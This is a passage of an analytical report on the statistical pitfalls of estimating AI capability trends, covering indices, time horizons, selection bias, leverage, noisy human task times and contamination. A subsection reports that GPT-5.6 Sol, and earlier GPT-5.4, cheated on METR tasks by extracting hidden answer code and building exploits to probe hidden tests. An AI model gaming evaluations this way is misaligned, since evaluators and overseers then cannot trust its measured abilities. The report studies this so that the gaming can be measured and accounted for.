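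The index's leader can also be uncertain. GPT-4 led for roughly a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the September table, Claude 3 Opus ended that lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, but the two models' intervals are 9 and 7 points wide.

The values also change over time. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can shift the values of others. In an earlier Epoch table, whose newest model dates from September 2025, GPT-4 had 125.7 points, GPT-4.5 had 136.5 and Grok 4 had 145.9. A year later they had 126.2, 137.6 and 146.9. Most well-known models moved by about a point or less, but Kimi K2 rose from 134.9 to 140.6, presumably because Epoch had added results for it.

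One point is about 26 days of progress at the current rate, and more than the gain of several record holders. If an evaluator takes one model's value from an old table and the next model's from a new one, re-estimation alone could produce an apparent gain or loss, so a trend line needs values from a single fit.

### One number for many skills

The equation assumes that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The equation still predicts scores fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

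The prediction errors show where models specialise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

Ho and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis for Epoch in which Greg Burnham used principal components analysis to find the combinations of benchmarks on which models differ most. The first component was close to general capability. The second separated models that are good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics from those with the opposite profile. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Claude models are often strong at coding and weak at the other two. Together the two components explained most of the variation in scores.

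Epoch AI addresses this problem by publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model has an overall ECI of 155 and a mathematics value of 160, it does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall ECI of 160. These indices show which models are unusually strong in a field, but not whether one field is advancing faster than others, because, as *Domain-specific ECI* warns, the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

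Another option is to estimate several abilities for each model. A Bayesian version from September 2026 estimates four, which its developers interpret as abstract reasoning, scientific knowledge, work on long tasks and older question-answering tests. It also includes human test-takers, whose strengths and weaknesses are often the opposite of AI models'. Most people find abstract puzzles easy but can do little better than guess on graduate-level science questions.

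The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a one-ability version. However, only 6% of the possible scores existed, so very different sets of abilities explained the data equally well. To get consistent results, the developers had to add assumptions, including that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. That assumption builds some of the rise over time into the results, which loses part of the Rosetta Stone method's appeal.

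Specialisation matters less for estimating a trend than for comparing two models, because it mostly adds scatter around the trend line. But the slope is an average over the skills the benchmarks cover, so rapid progress in coding could hide a standstill in another skill.

### Problems with the scores that go into the index

The equation treats each benchmark as a unit, whatever its size. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, it would count twice, even with the same questions and answers. Epoch's current list includes the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, so for a model with scores on both, much the same problems count twice. This also makes the intervals too narrow, because the fit treats the two scores as independent evidence.

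Fitting individual questions, as in the previous section, would solve this, but too few benchmarks publish results for each question. The random-removal test is somewhat reassuring, because if dropping benchmarks hardly changes the trend, counting a few twice probably won't either.

New benchmarks cause a different problem. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because few models do well on them and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Such low scores give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Suppose two models 10 ECI points apart score 2% and 5% on a new test. Their log odds are −3.89 and −2.94, so the slope is 0.095 and the test's difficulty is 31 points above the better model. If the better model had scored 7%, the difficulty would be only 20 points above it. A difference of two percentage points, which could easily be chance,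 moves the estimate by 11 points, or more than nine months of progress.

Overestimating a test's difficulty has little effect on the models' capability estimates, because a low score on a very hard test has little influence on them. The difficulty estimate also improves once later models reach the middle of the curve. Epoch's current rules reduce the problem further by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

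Differences between test setups are the hardest problem to correct. Epoch runs some benchmarks itself in a consistent way, but for most it uses scores from outside sources, where prompts and agent software can differ from model to model. When a model had several scores on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, which favours models that people have tested more often.

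Developers may also publish only flattering results. To limit this, Epoch AI adds its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. Estimating each benchmark's noise also helps, but only with differences in test setup that vary from model to model. If setups improve steadily, all newer models score higher and the capability trend becomes steeper.

### A second index built another way

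*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a separate capability index to measure how fast AI is getting cheaper. The index uses 4,605 scores from 782 models on 64 benchmarks. The scores come from Epoch's collection, so this is a second method applied to much of the same data.

The main difference is how the fit treats scores near the floor and ceiling. Zhu converts every score to log odds before fitting, so the step from 98% to 99% counts as much as the step from 50% to 67%. In a least-squares fit to percentages, the first step barely counts. Zhu also links old and new models through ten anchor benchmarks, estimating the anchors' difficulties first and holding them fixed while fitting everything else, so that new benchmarks with few scores can't distort the scale.

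Despite these differences, the two indices rank models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across 504 models. Zhu's fit doesn't use release dates either, and capability and release date have a rank correlation of 0.88 among the 757 models with a known date. These include both weak and strong models, so the rise in capability over time doesn't depend on selecting record holders.

Zhu found that the estimates are more precise for stronger models. The median standard error is 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth. Zhu had expected the opposite, because the best models score close to 100% on many tests, but developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks, which outweighs this ceiling effect. Old models with few results have the least precise estimates, and they strongly influence the slope of a trend that goes back several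 years.

In Epoch AI's ECI table, weak old models have the widest intervals. The interval for LLaMA-7B, from 2023, spans 18 points, compared with 2 for GPT-5.1. But the intervals widen again at the top, to more than 6 points for Claude Fable 5. One likely reason is that Epoch fixes the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at 20 points. Any error in measuring that distance stretches or shrinks the whole scale, and it affects models more the further they are from these two anchors. GPT-5.1 scores very close to GPT-5, which would help explain its narrow interval.

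Zhu also tested whether the index depends on particular benchmarks. Six of the nine anchor benchmarks that could be tested behaved differently for models from different years, possibly because some models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six barely changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.998) but did change the distances between them. One standard deviation of capability corresponded to a difference of 1.00 in the logarithm of a model's price with all ten anchors, and 0.48 without the six. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about how far apart models are.

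The slope of a capability trend also depends on the distances between scores, so the warning applies here too, but the estimated rate of progress changed less than the link with price when the six suspect anchors were removed. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations between January 2025 and July 2026 with all the anchors, and by 1.55 without those six. Measuring in standard deviations hides any change that stretches the whole scale evenly.

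## Which models enter the fit, and what release dates stand for

Epoch AI fitted its trend of 14 points a year to 13 record holders out of the hundreds of models in the index. An evaluator could also fit a line to every release, or to one developer's releases, and each line would measure a different trend.

### Every release, the frontier or one developer

A line fitted through every release shows how fast the typical new model improves. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so many small releases can flatten this line while the best models keep improving. A line through frontier models shows what the most capable AI can do at a given date. A line through one developer's releases shows that developer's pace, but it has the fewest points, and successive models from one developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

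Ho and colleagues list the capabilities of 17 well-known models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. Least-squares lines through different subsets of that list give these results:

| Models in the fit | Number | Slope in units a year (95% interval) | Height of the line on July 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the list | 17 | 0.50 (0.37–0.63) | 2.44 |
| Record holders | 9 | 0.50 (0.31–0.68) | 2.51 |
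| OpenAI | 10 | 0.46 (0.24–0.69) | 2.47 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 0.48 (0.41–0.55) | 2.33 |

The lines have nearly the same slope and differ mainly in height. Anthropic's line is 0.18 units below the record holders' line, or about four months of progress. OpenAI's models scatter more widely than Anthropic's, probably because the list includes four of OpenAI's "mini" models and none of Anthropic's smallest. All 17 models are prominent, so the first row may not be a good guide to a fit through every release.

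The frequency of releases can also distort a trend. Suppose an evaluator records the best available model each day. If a new record holder comes out once a year, the best available model is on average six months behind the underlying trend. If one comes out every month, the lag averages half a month. A switch from yearly to monthly releases therefore looks like an extra five and a half months of progress, even if the underlying pace never changes.

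Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) deals with this by drawing straight lines between successive record holders and reading a value off them for each day. It compares the results with those from three other ways of preparing the data: using record holders only, the main numbered releases of three developers, or the best available model on each day. The main conclusion, that progress had sped up on three of four measures, held under all four ways of preparing the data.

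### Record holders tend to be lucky

A record holder has the highest of several noisy scores, so its score tends to overstate its ability, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose several equally capable models take a test and their chance errors are independent. On average, the highest of three scores is 0.85 standard errors above the models' true level, the highest of five is 1.16 above, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. If the standard error is 3 points, those gaps are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.6 points.

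If the number of competing models stays constant, every record is too high by about the same amount, so the fitted line is too high but its slope is right. If the number grows, later records are inflated more than earlier ones, and the slope is too steep. For example, if three models compete in the first quarter of a ten-quarter series and ten compete in the last, the last record is inflated by 2.1 points more than the first. This adds about 0.2 points per quarter to the slope, which is a serious error if the true gain is 0.5 points per quarter and a modest one if it is 1.5.

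Record scores can rise even without any progress. If ten equally capable models come out one after another and their scores differ only by noise, the expected number that set a record, counting the first, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

The bias is usually smaller in practice, partly because models that answer the same questions have correlated errors. Wang found that a paired difference has about the same standard error as a single score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' errors, which multiplies the bias by √0.5, or about 0.7. Models also differ in capability, so only a few are close enough to the top to get the highest score by luck.

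In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the bias on 14 public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, and the researchers estimated the true figure at 78.3%. The difference of 0.9 points is about half the standard error of a single score. The largest bias, 3.9 points, was on a benchmark with only 50 tasks. Halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks.

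The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those steps were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a lead larger than the estimated bias. That threshold is rough because the previous record was also inflated, so the two errors partly cancel.

For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the false slope is probably small. Suppose a typical model's value has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the number of close competitors grew from three to ten over two years. Luck alone would then raise the records by about 0.9 points, or 0.45 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year.

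### Shrinkage and hierarchical models

Shrinkage reduces the bias by moving each score towards the value the evaluator would expect for such a model. Noisy scores move further than precise ones:

adjusted score = expected score + w × (measured score − expected score), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the score, and τ is the typical distance between a model's true score and the expected one. Suppose ten models come out in the same month, their true scores vary by 2 points and the standard error is 3 points. Then w is 4/13, or 0.31. The highest measured score will be about 5.6 points above the average, but that model's true score will be only about 1.7 points above it. Shrinkage gives the right answer, since 0.31 × 5.6 is 1.7.

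A hierarchical model makes this adjustment for all the AI models at once and estimates τ from the data. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the same approach for the questions within a test, as a compromise between treating all questions as alike and treating each separately. It gives more stable results than either extreme, especially when some questions have many more attempts than others.

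In a trend analysis, the expected score has to depend on the release date. Shrinking every score towards one overall average raises the early scores, lowers the late ones, and makes the slope too flat. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids this by including the dates, although its estimates then depend partly on the assumed shape of the trend. The fit should also include models that didn't set records. If it includes only record-setters, the expected score is too high, and shrinking towards it leaves much of the bias in place.

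Xu and colleagues correct the bias without assuming any such pattern. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with replacement, and rank the entries on those tasks. Each time, they subtract the top entry's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the drawn tasks. They estimate the bias by averaging these differences and scaling the average down to the noise of the full benchmark.

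The method was checked by ranking the entries on one half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winners' scores were overstated by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. The method needs results for every task, and it can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

### One early or late model can set the slope

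The earliest and latest releases influence the slope most. Statisticians measure this influence by a release's leverage, which is how far the line moves at that release's date when its score rises by one unit:

leverage = 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(t − t̄)²

For ten equally spaced releases, the first and last each have a leverage of 0.35, and the middle two each have a leverage of 0.10. In the earlier example of ten releases, raising the last score by 3 points would increase the slope from 1.45 to 1.61 points per release. The same change to a middle score would change the slope by about 0.02.

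An isolated model can have far more influence. The five 2025 releases in METR's table gave a doubling time of 118 days. Adding GPT-2, which had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, lengthens it to 192 days. GPT-2's leverage is 0.99, so the line runs almost exactly through it. Doubling GPT-2's horizon to 4 seconds would raise the doubling time to 209 days, whereas doubling Claude Opus 4's horizon would change it by only 3 days.

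GPT-2 matters less in METR's own long series because that series includes other early models. However, METR (2026) carried over the earliest models' horizons from its old tasks.

High leverage does no harm if the measurement is accurate, but in Zhu's index the median standard error is 0.197 for models released in 2024 and 0.097 for those released in 2026.

A simple check is to refit the line with each model left out in turn. If leaving out one model changes the slope markedly, the evaluator should report the slope with and without it. Epoch AI used a version of this check to compare possible shapes of the trend. It counted a curve among the best if it did better than the overall best curve in at least 5% of the refits.

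### Models that nobody tested

A missing release widens the error bars, but it biases the slope only if the release is missing for a reason related to the model's capability. For example, the slope can be biased if a tester skips models that look weak, but not if the tester skips every model released in August because of holidays.

Suppose the true scores of each year's releases have a standard deviation of 5 points, and testers measure every model in the first year but only the better half in the last. The last year's average measured score is then 4 points too high, and the line through all tested models is too steep. A trend through the frontier is safer, because a model that is really behind would not have entered the fit anyway. It can still be wrong if testers misjudge a model and skip it when it would have set a record.

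METR left some older models out of its January 2026 update partly because they were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. On public leaderboards, developers often decide which models appear. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) warns that its sample contains only models that vendors chose to submit, so its findings apply only to that leaderboard. Ho and colleagues' results hardly changed when they varied their rule for excluding models with few benchmark scores, which is reassuring, but this check doesn't cover models with no scores. Testing a few skipped models, chosen at random, would show whether testers were right to expect that they wouldn't affect the trend.

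A hierarchical model can't fully make up for missing results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits such a model to nine benchmarks for AI agents and warns that the model will produce estimates even for comparisons the data can't support. If two groups of benchmarks have no AI models or agent software in common, the comparison between them comes from the assumptions built into the fit.

### What drives the slope

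Release date stands in for several causes of rising capability. Developers train newer models with more computing power and better algorithms, let them use more computing power while they work on a task, and train them more on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. These changes have happened together, so a slope on release date measures their combined effect and can't show how much each contributed.

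Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate some of the causes. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

log odds of the score = constant + slope × log(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

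Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. The period effect represents improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect represents a company's own methods. A tenfold increase in compute raised the log odds by 0.79. Shared improvements between the first and last periods raised them by about 0.7, as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would. Over the same time, the best model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, which corresponds to an increase of 2.9 in the log odds.

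At the frontier, compute accounted for most of the performance: 77% for the leading model of the first period and 88% for GPT-4.5, the leading model of the last period. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in performance. Better methods mattered more away from the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold.

The split between compute and methods at the frontier is less certain than these percentages suggest. Newer frontier models also tend to use more compute, so the effect of compute has to be estimated largely from smaller models and assumed to be the same for the largest. The equation also leaves out the compute models use when answering, which became more important with the first reasoning models.

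Comparing models of different sizes from one family keeps the algorithms nearly constant. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker made this comparison for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimating most of the task horizons from benchmark scores. After adjusting for baseline differences between families and between benchmarks, a single straight line relating log horizon to log compute explained 91% of the variation. The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

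In Whitfill and colleagues' theory, algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. OpenAI projected that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. Under that projection, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033, while extending the trend on release date gives 2029. Both forecasts fit the past, when compute and horizon grew at steady rates. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers' labour, limits progress, so their forecast would fail if AI systems could speed up algorithmic research without more compute.

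*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason compute and algorithms are hard to separate. Some innovations save more compute in larger models, so growing compute budgets make the same ideas look like continuing algorithmic progress. Two such innovations, the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88% of the efficiency gains in the paper's extrapolation, measured on a logarithmic scale.

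The amount of compute a model can use during testing also affects the measured trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models that received large compute budgets for each task. Its rank correlations imply that the newer of two models did better about 97% of the time on cybersecurity challenges and 93% on FrontierMath, but only 53% on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. On every benchmark, newer models also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. Greater compute use therefore explains only part of their improvement, but a tester who gives newer models larger budgets than older ones will find a steeper trend.

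Even a clear bend in the trend can have several causes. Epoch AI found that capability made a one-time jump with reasoning models, then rose two to three times faster among them than among other models. But within a few months of each other, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct results, and models began to write out long chains of reasoning and use more compute to answer. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, where models get only five attempts and no outside tools, though there was only about a year of earlier data to compare with. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on that kind of setting.

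### A made-up release date

A study of software developers shows how easily a general trend can look like the effect of a particular release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes. This count measures the developers' productivity, not the AI models' benchmark performance.

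The researchers chose three of the Claude models released during that time and estimated the step in output after each release. They controlled for each developer's usual output and accumulated use of AI, and for the company's announcement of a target to double productivity. The estimates used the 564 developers with at least three active months.

| Date of the assumed step | Estimated change in output |
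|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | −12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | −19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | +85% |
| Made-up release (August 2025) | −21% |

He and colleagues tested the made-up date in a separate fit, in place of the three real ones. None of the three models came out that month, so a method that detects the effects of their releases should have found no change. It found a 21% fall in output, which was larger than the changes at the first two real dates and would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. GPT-5 did come out that August, but a new model is an unlikely cause of a fall in output. They conclude that the method was picking up drift over the calendar year. Developers' use of AI grew throughout the period, and average monthly spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The company's records also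 don't show who used which model, or when anyone switched.

Developers' output roughly doubled by April 2026, but the data can't show how much of that gain came from each release. So the negative numbers don't mean that Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 made developers slower, and the 85% is not evidence of what Opus 4.6 added. Evaluators who attribute a bend in a capability trend to one release or training method can run the same check by moving the bend to dates when nothing happened and seeing whether the fit improves just as much.

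## Errors that more releases do not average out

Adding releases to a trend averages out errors that vary at random from model to model. It doesn't remove an error that grows or shrinks with release date, because the fitted slope includes the trend in that error as well as the change in capability.

### How an error changes the slope

Suppose each measured value is the true value plus an error e. The formula for the least-squares slope then splits into two parts:

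fitted slope = true slope + Σ(t − t̄)e / Σ(t − t̄)²

The second part is the slope of a line fitted through the errors alone, and the fitted trend is wrong by exactly that amount. An error that is the same for every model does not bias the trend. But if an error makes horizons look 0.1 doublings too long in the first year, 0.2 in the second and 0.3 in the third, the fitted rate is 0.1 doublings a year too high, however many releases there are.

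The horizons that METR published for five 2025 releases gave a doubling time of 118 days. Suppose the true horizon of the last release, Claude Opus 4.5, were 36% lower, which would reduce its base-2 logarithm by 0.64. The model came out 158 days after the average release date, and the squared deviations from that date sum to 45,470. The slope would therefore fall by 158 × 0.64/45,470, or 0.0022 doublings per day, and the doubling time would rise to 160 days. The same cut to Claude Opus 4, near the middle of the series, would change the doubling time only to 113 days.

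More releases would dilute a mistake in a single horizon, but not an error that grows with each new model. Suppose the measured horizons were right in February 2025 and the error grew steadily until the true horizon was 36% below the measured one in November. The true doubling time would then be 163 days. A fit to fifty releases from those nine months would still give a doubling time of about 118 days, with a much smaller standard error.

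The 36% figure is one estimate of the error in METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the Opus line. It comes from a March 2026 note for METR in which Alex Barry tested how much the horizons depend on the analysis.

### Curves that fall too slowly

The regularisation mistake that METR had just corrected was of this kind. It penalised steep success curves, so every model's fitted curve fell a little too slowly as tasks got longer. This overstated the horizons of strong models and understated those of weak ones. A strong model's results are mostly on tasks shorter than its horizon. They fix the left side of the curve, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A weak model's results are mostly on tasks that are too long for it. They fix the right side, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length.

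The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, so the mistake had made growth look too fast. The later drop in Opus 4.5's horizon to 4.9 hours would by itself lengthen the doubling time across the five releases from 118 to 124 days.

The logistic curve can also come out too flat even when the fit has no penalty term. A curve with a 12-hour horizon and METR's average β of 0.6 predicts success on 99.7% of one-minute tasks, but real models occasionally fail such tasks. Fitting selects the curve that makes the actual results most probable, so a few failures with very low predicted probability can flatten the whole curve.

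Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. The altered model was strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially.

Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. One used the same slope for all models, another capped predicted success at 99.5%, and several did not assume an exact curve shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The shared-slope fit best predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, and it puts Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours and 20 minutes. Several other curves predicted the left-out results about as well as METR's own, so it is unclear from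 the data which horizon is right.

The choice of curve has had a modest effect on the trend so far. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, guyko81 refitted the data for 18 models with a curve that assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days for the 50% horizon and fell from 121 to 111 days for the 80% horizon. But the series ends in December 2025, before Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of curve.

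### Noise in the human times

The figures for how long tasks take people are imprecise. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' own estimates fall within a factor of about 4. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but this is least often possible for long tasks. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has few very long tasks and has to guess how long they take people more often than for shorter tasks.

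Errors in the recorded task times don't simply cancel. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Errors in both directions also mix easy and hard tasks along the time scale, so success appears to fall more slowly with task length than it really does. This makes the fitted curve too shallow and the 50% horizons of the strongest models too long.

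As a simple check, Barry capped task times at 8 hours. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10–15%, and older models' horizons changed less. Some horizons stayed above 8 hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't fully explain them.

A second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts from the fact that an analyst can't remove the noise from the times but can add more. Barry first estimated the existing noise from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both a guess and a measured time. The next step was to multiply the task times by random factors, make 200 altered datasets for each level of added noise, and refit the horizons each time. A curve through the results describes how the horizon responds:

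horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(kλ)

Here λ is the variance of the added noise divided by the variance of the noise already present, and k is fitted to the simulations. Setting λ to −1 extends the curve back to times without any noise. For Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.57. Removing the original noise should shorten it by the same factor, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, which is the 36% reduction used in the example above.

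The uncertainty is large. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Barry can't rule out any true reduction between 0 and 60%. The method also assumes that the curve keeps its shape at lower noise levels, where there are no data to check it. For models before Opus 4.5, however, the estimated effect on the 50% horizon was small. If that is right, the error appears only at the end of the series, where it steepens the line.

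In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes a different complaint, that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. This is a serious objection to reading a horizon as a number of hours of human work. It matters less for the doubling time, which is wrong only if the error in the times depends on task length. Suppose the times are right for one-minute tasks but twice too long for eight-hour tasks. Progress from the first length to the second would then be 7.9 doublings instead of 8.9, and the true doubling time would be 13% longer than the measured one.

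### The end of the task collection

METR's collection has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls even the expanded version "nearly saturated". For a model with a one-hour horizon, the collection has plenty of shorter and longer tasks, so the model's successes on the former and failures on the latter show fairly directly where its success rate crosses 50%. Few tasks are longer than Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, so its estimated crossing point depends more on the assumed shape of the success-rate curve and on the recorded times of a handful of tasks.

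This is why all the errors described so far are largest for the strongest models. Those models are usually also the newest, so they have high leverage. Among the five releases of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 has a leverage of 0.75 and Claude Opus 4 has a leverage of 0.22.

On a benchmark scored in percentages, the trend flattens as scores approach 100%. A time horizon has no upper limit, and the fitted curve can produce one far longer than the tasks used to estimate it.

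When a model's horizon is near the upper end of the range of task lengths, a few tasks can change it a great deal. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5–10% in either direction, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from the five tasks of RE-Bench, a research-engineering benchmark, all of which are public. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had success rates of 0, 25, 25 and 50%, while Opus 4.6 had rates between 86 and 100%.

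Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR's November 2026 measurements include some. But they won't necessarily make human times more precise, because timing people on tasks that take weeks is expensive. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of that work that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Scoring a model that cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the curve. In an evaluation published in June 2026, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another case, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

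The horizon depends on what the tester does with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating attempts as failures can make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative about the model. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

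An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had a smaller gap. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news report, that its horizon was 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating counted as success. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon went through one doubling under the standard rule and more than four doublings under the lenient one. Two models are too few to show that cheating is becoming more common. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.

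METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in capabilities. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but if an analyst chose whichever of the three horizons best fit the trend, that value couldn't count as evidence for the trend.

### Training on the test

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. Both can raise a model's score more than they raise its underlying capability, but they make the measured trend too steep only if they inflate newer models' scores more than older models'.

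Barry's comparison of public and private tasks directly checks for contamination. If newer models had memorised more of the public tasks, leaving those tasks out should lower their horizons more than it lowers those of older models. The 50% horizons show no such pattern before Opus 4.6. The 80% horizons are less reassuring, since most of the recent models do somewhat worse on the private tasks alone.

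For Opus 4.6, contamination is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench material. RE-Bench tasks involve writing code that runs faster or performs better, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of work in other tests too. Barry attributes the 40% drop to the influence of a few tasks.

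In Zhu's capability index, the estimated rise in capability was slightly larger without the six suspect anchor benchmarks, so memorised questions on those benchmarks probably don't explain the rise.

Training on similar tasks is harder to detect, because it would also help a model on private tasks. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025) that developers sometimes optimise models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications, but they did not say whether this had become more common.

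METR's horizons could be vulnerable to this kind of error. *How to game the METR plot* argues that few tasks fall in the range of lengths that determines a frontier model's horizon, so gains on a handful of them can move the result. It suggests that Anthropic's models may have had low success on tasks of two to four hours because the company was wary of training them for cybersecurity. That explanation is speculative, but a few tasks can have a large effect. Opus 4.6's horizon was two thirds longer with the public tasks than without them, and five tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference.

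If developers increasingly trained for benchmarks, benchmark results should improve faster than results on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that such a gap exists and is growing. Its author, Naam, estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The horizons projected from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, not to contamination.

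The evidence for a large gap is stronger than the evidence for a growing one. Naam's comparison of growth rates covers only June to October 2026, and it compares OpenAI's data with projected horizons, not measured ones. OpenAI's success rates from March to October suggest that the 50% horizon on its researchers' work doubled in about five months, not much slower than on benchmarks. A widening gap also wouldn't show whether developers were training for the tests or real work was harder to automate.

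None of these findings measures how contamination or training aimed at tests has changed from one year's models to the next. A tester could measure this by writing new tasks that closely match an old public benchmark and running models from several years on both. If newer models' scores dropped more from the benchmark to the new tasks than older models' scores did, the difference between the drops would estimate the bias in the trend's slope.

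### How far the confidence intervals protect the slope

Barry responds to worries about the analysis by arguing that reasonable changes to it generally leave a model's horizon inside METR's confidence interval. Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the interval already accounts for it. This is a fair defence of a single model's estimate, but a much weaker defence of the slope of the trend across releases.

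One reason is that the intervals for the newest models are so wide. Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding Opus 4.6 to the five releases of 2025 at its estimated horizon of 12 hours gives a doubling time of 107 days. The doubling time would be 68 days if its horizon were 66 hours, and 146 days if it were 5.3 hours. The other five horizons are the values from January, before METR corrected the regularisation. A change to the newest horizon within its interval can therefore change the estimated doubling time by more than a third.

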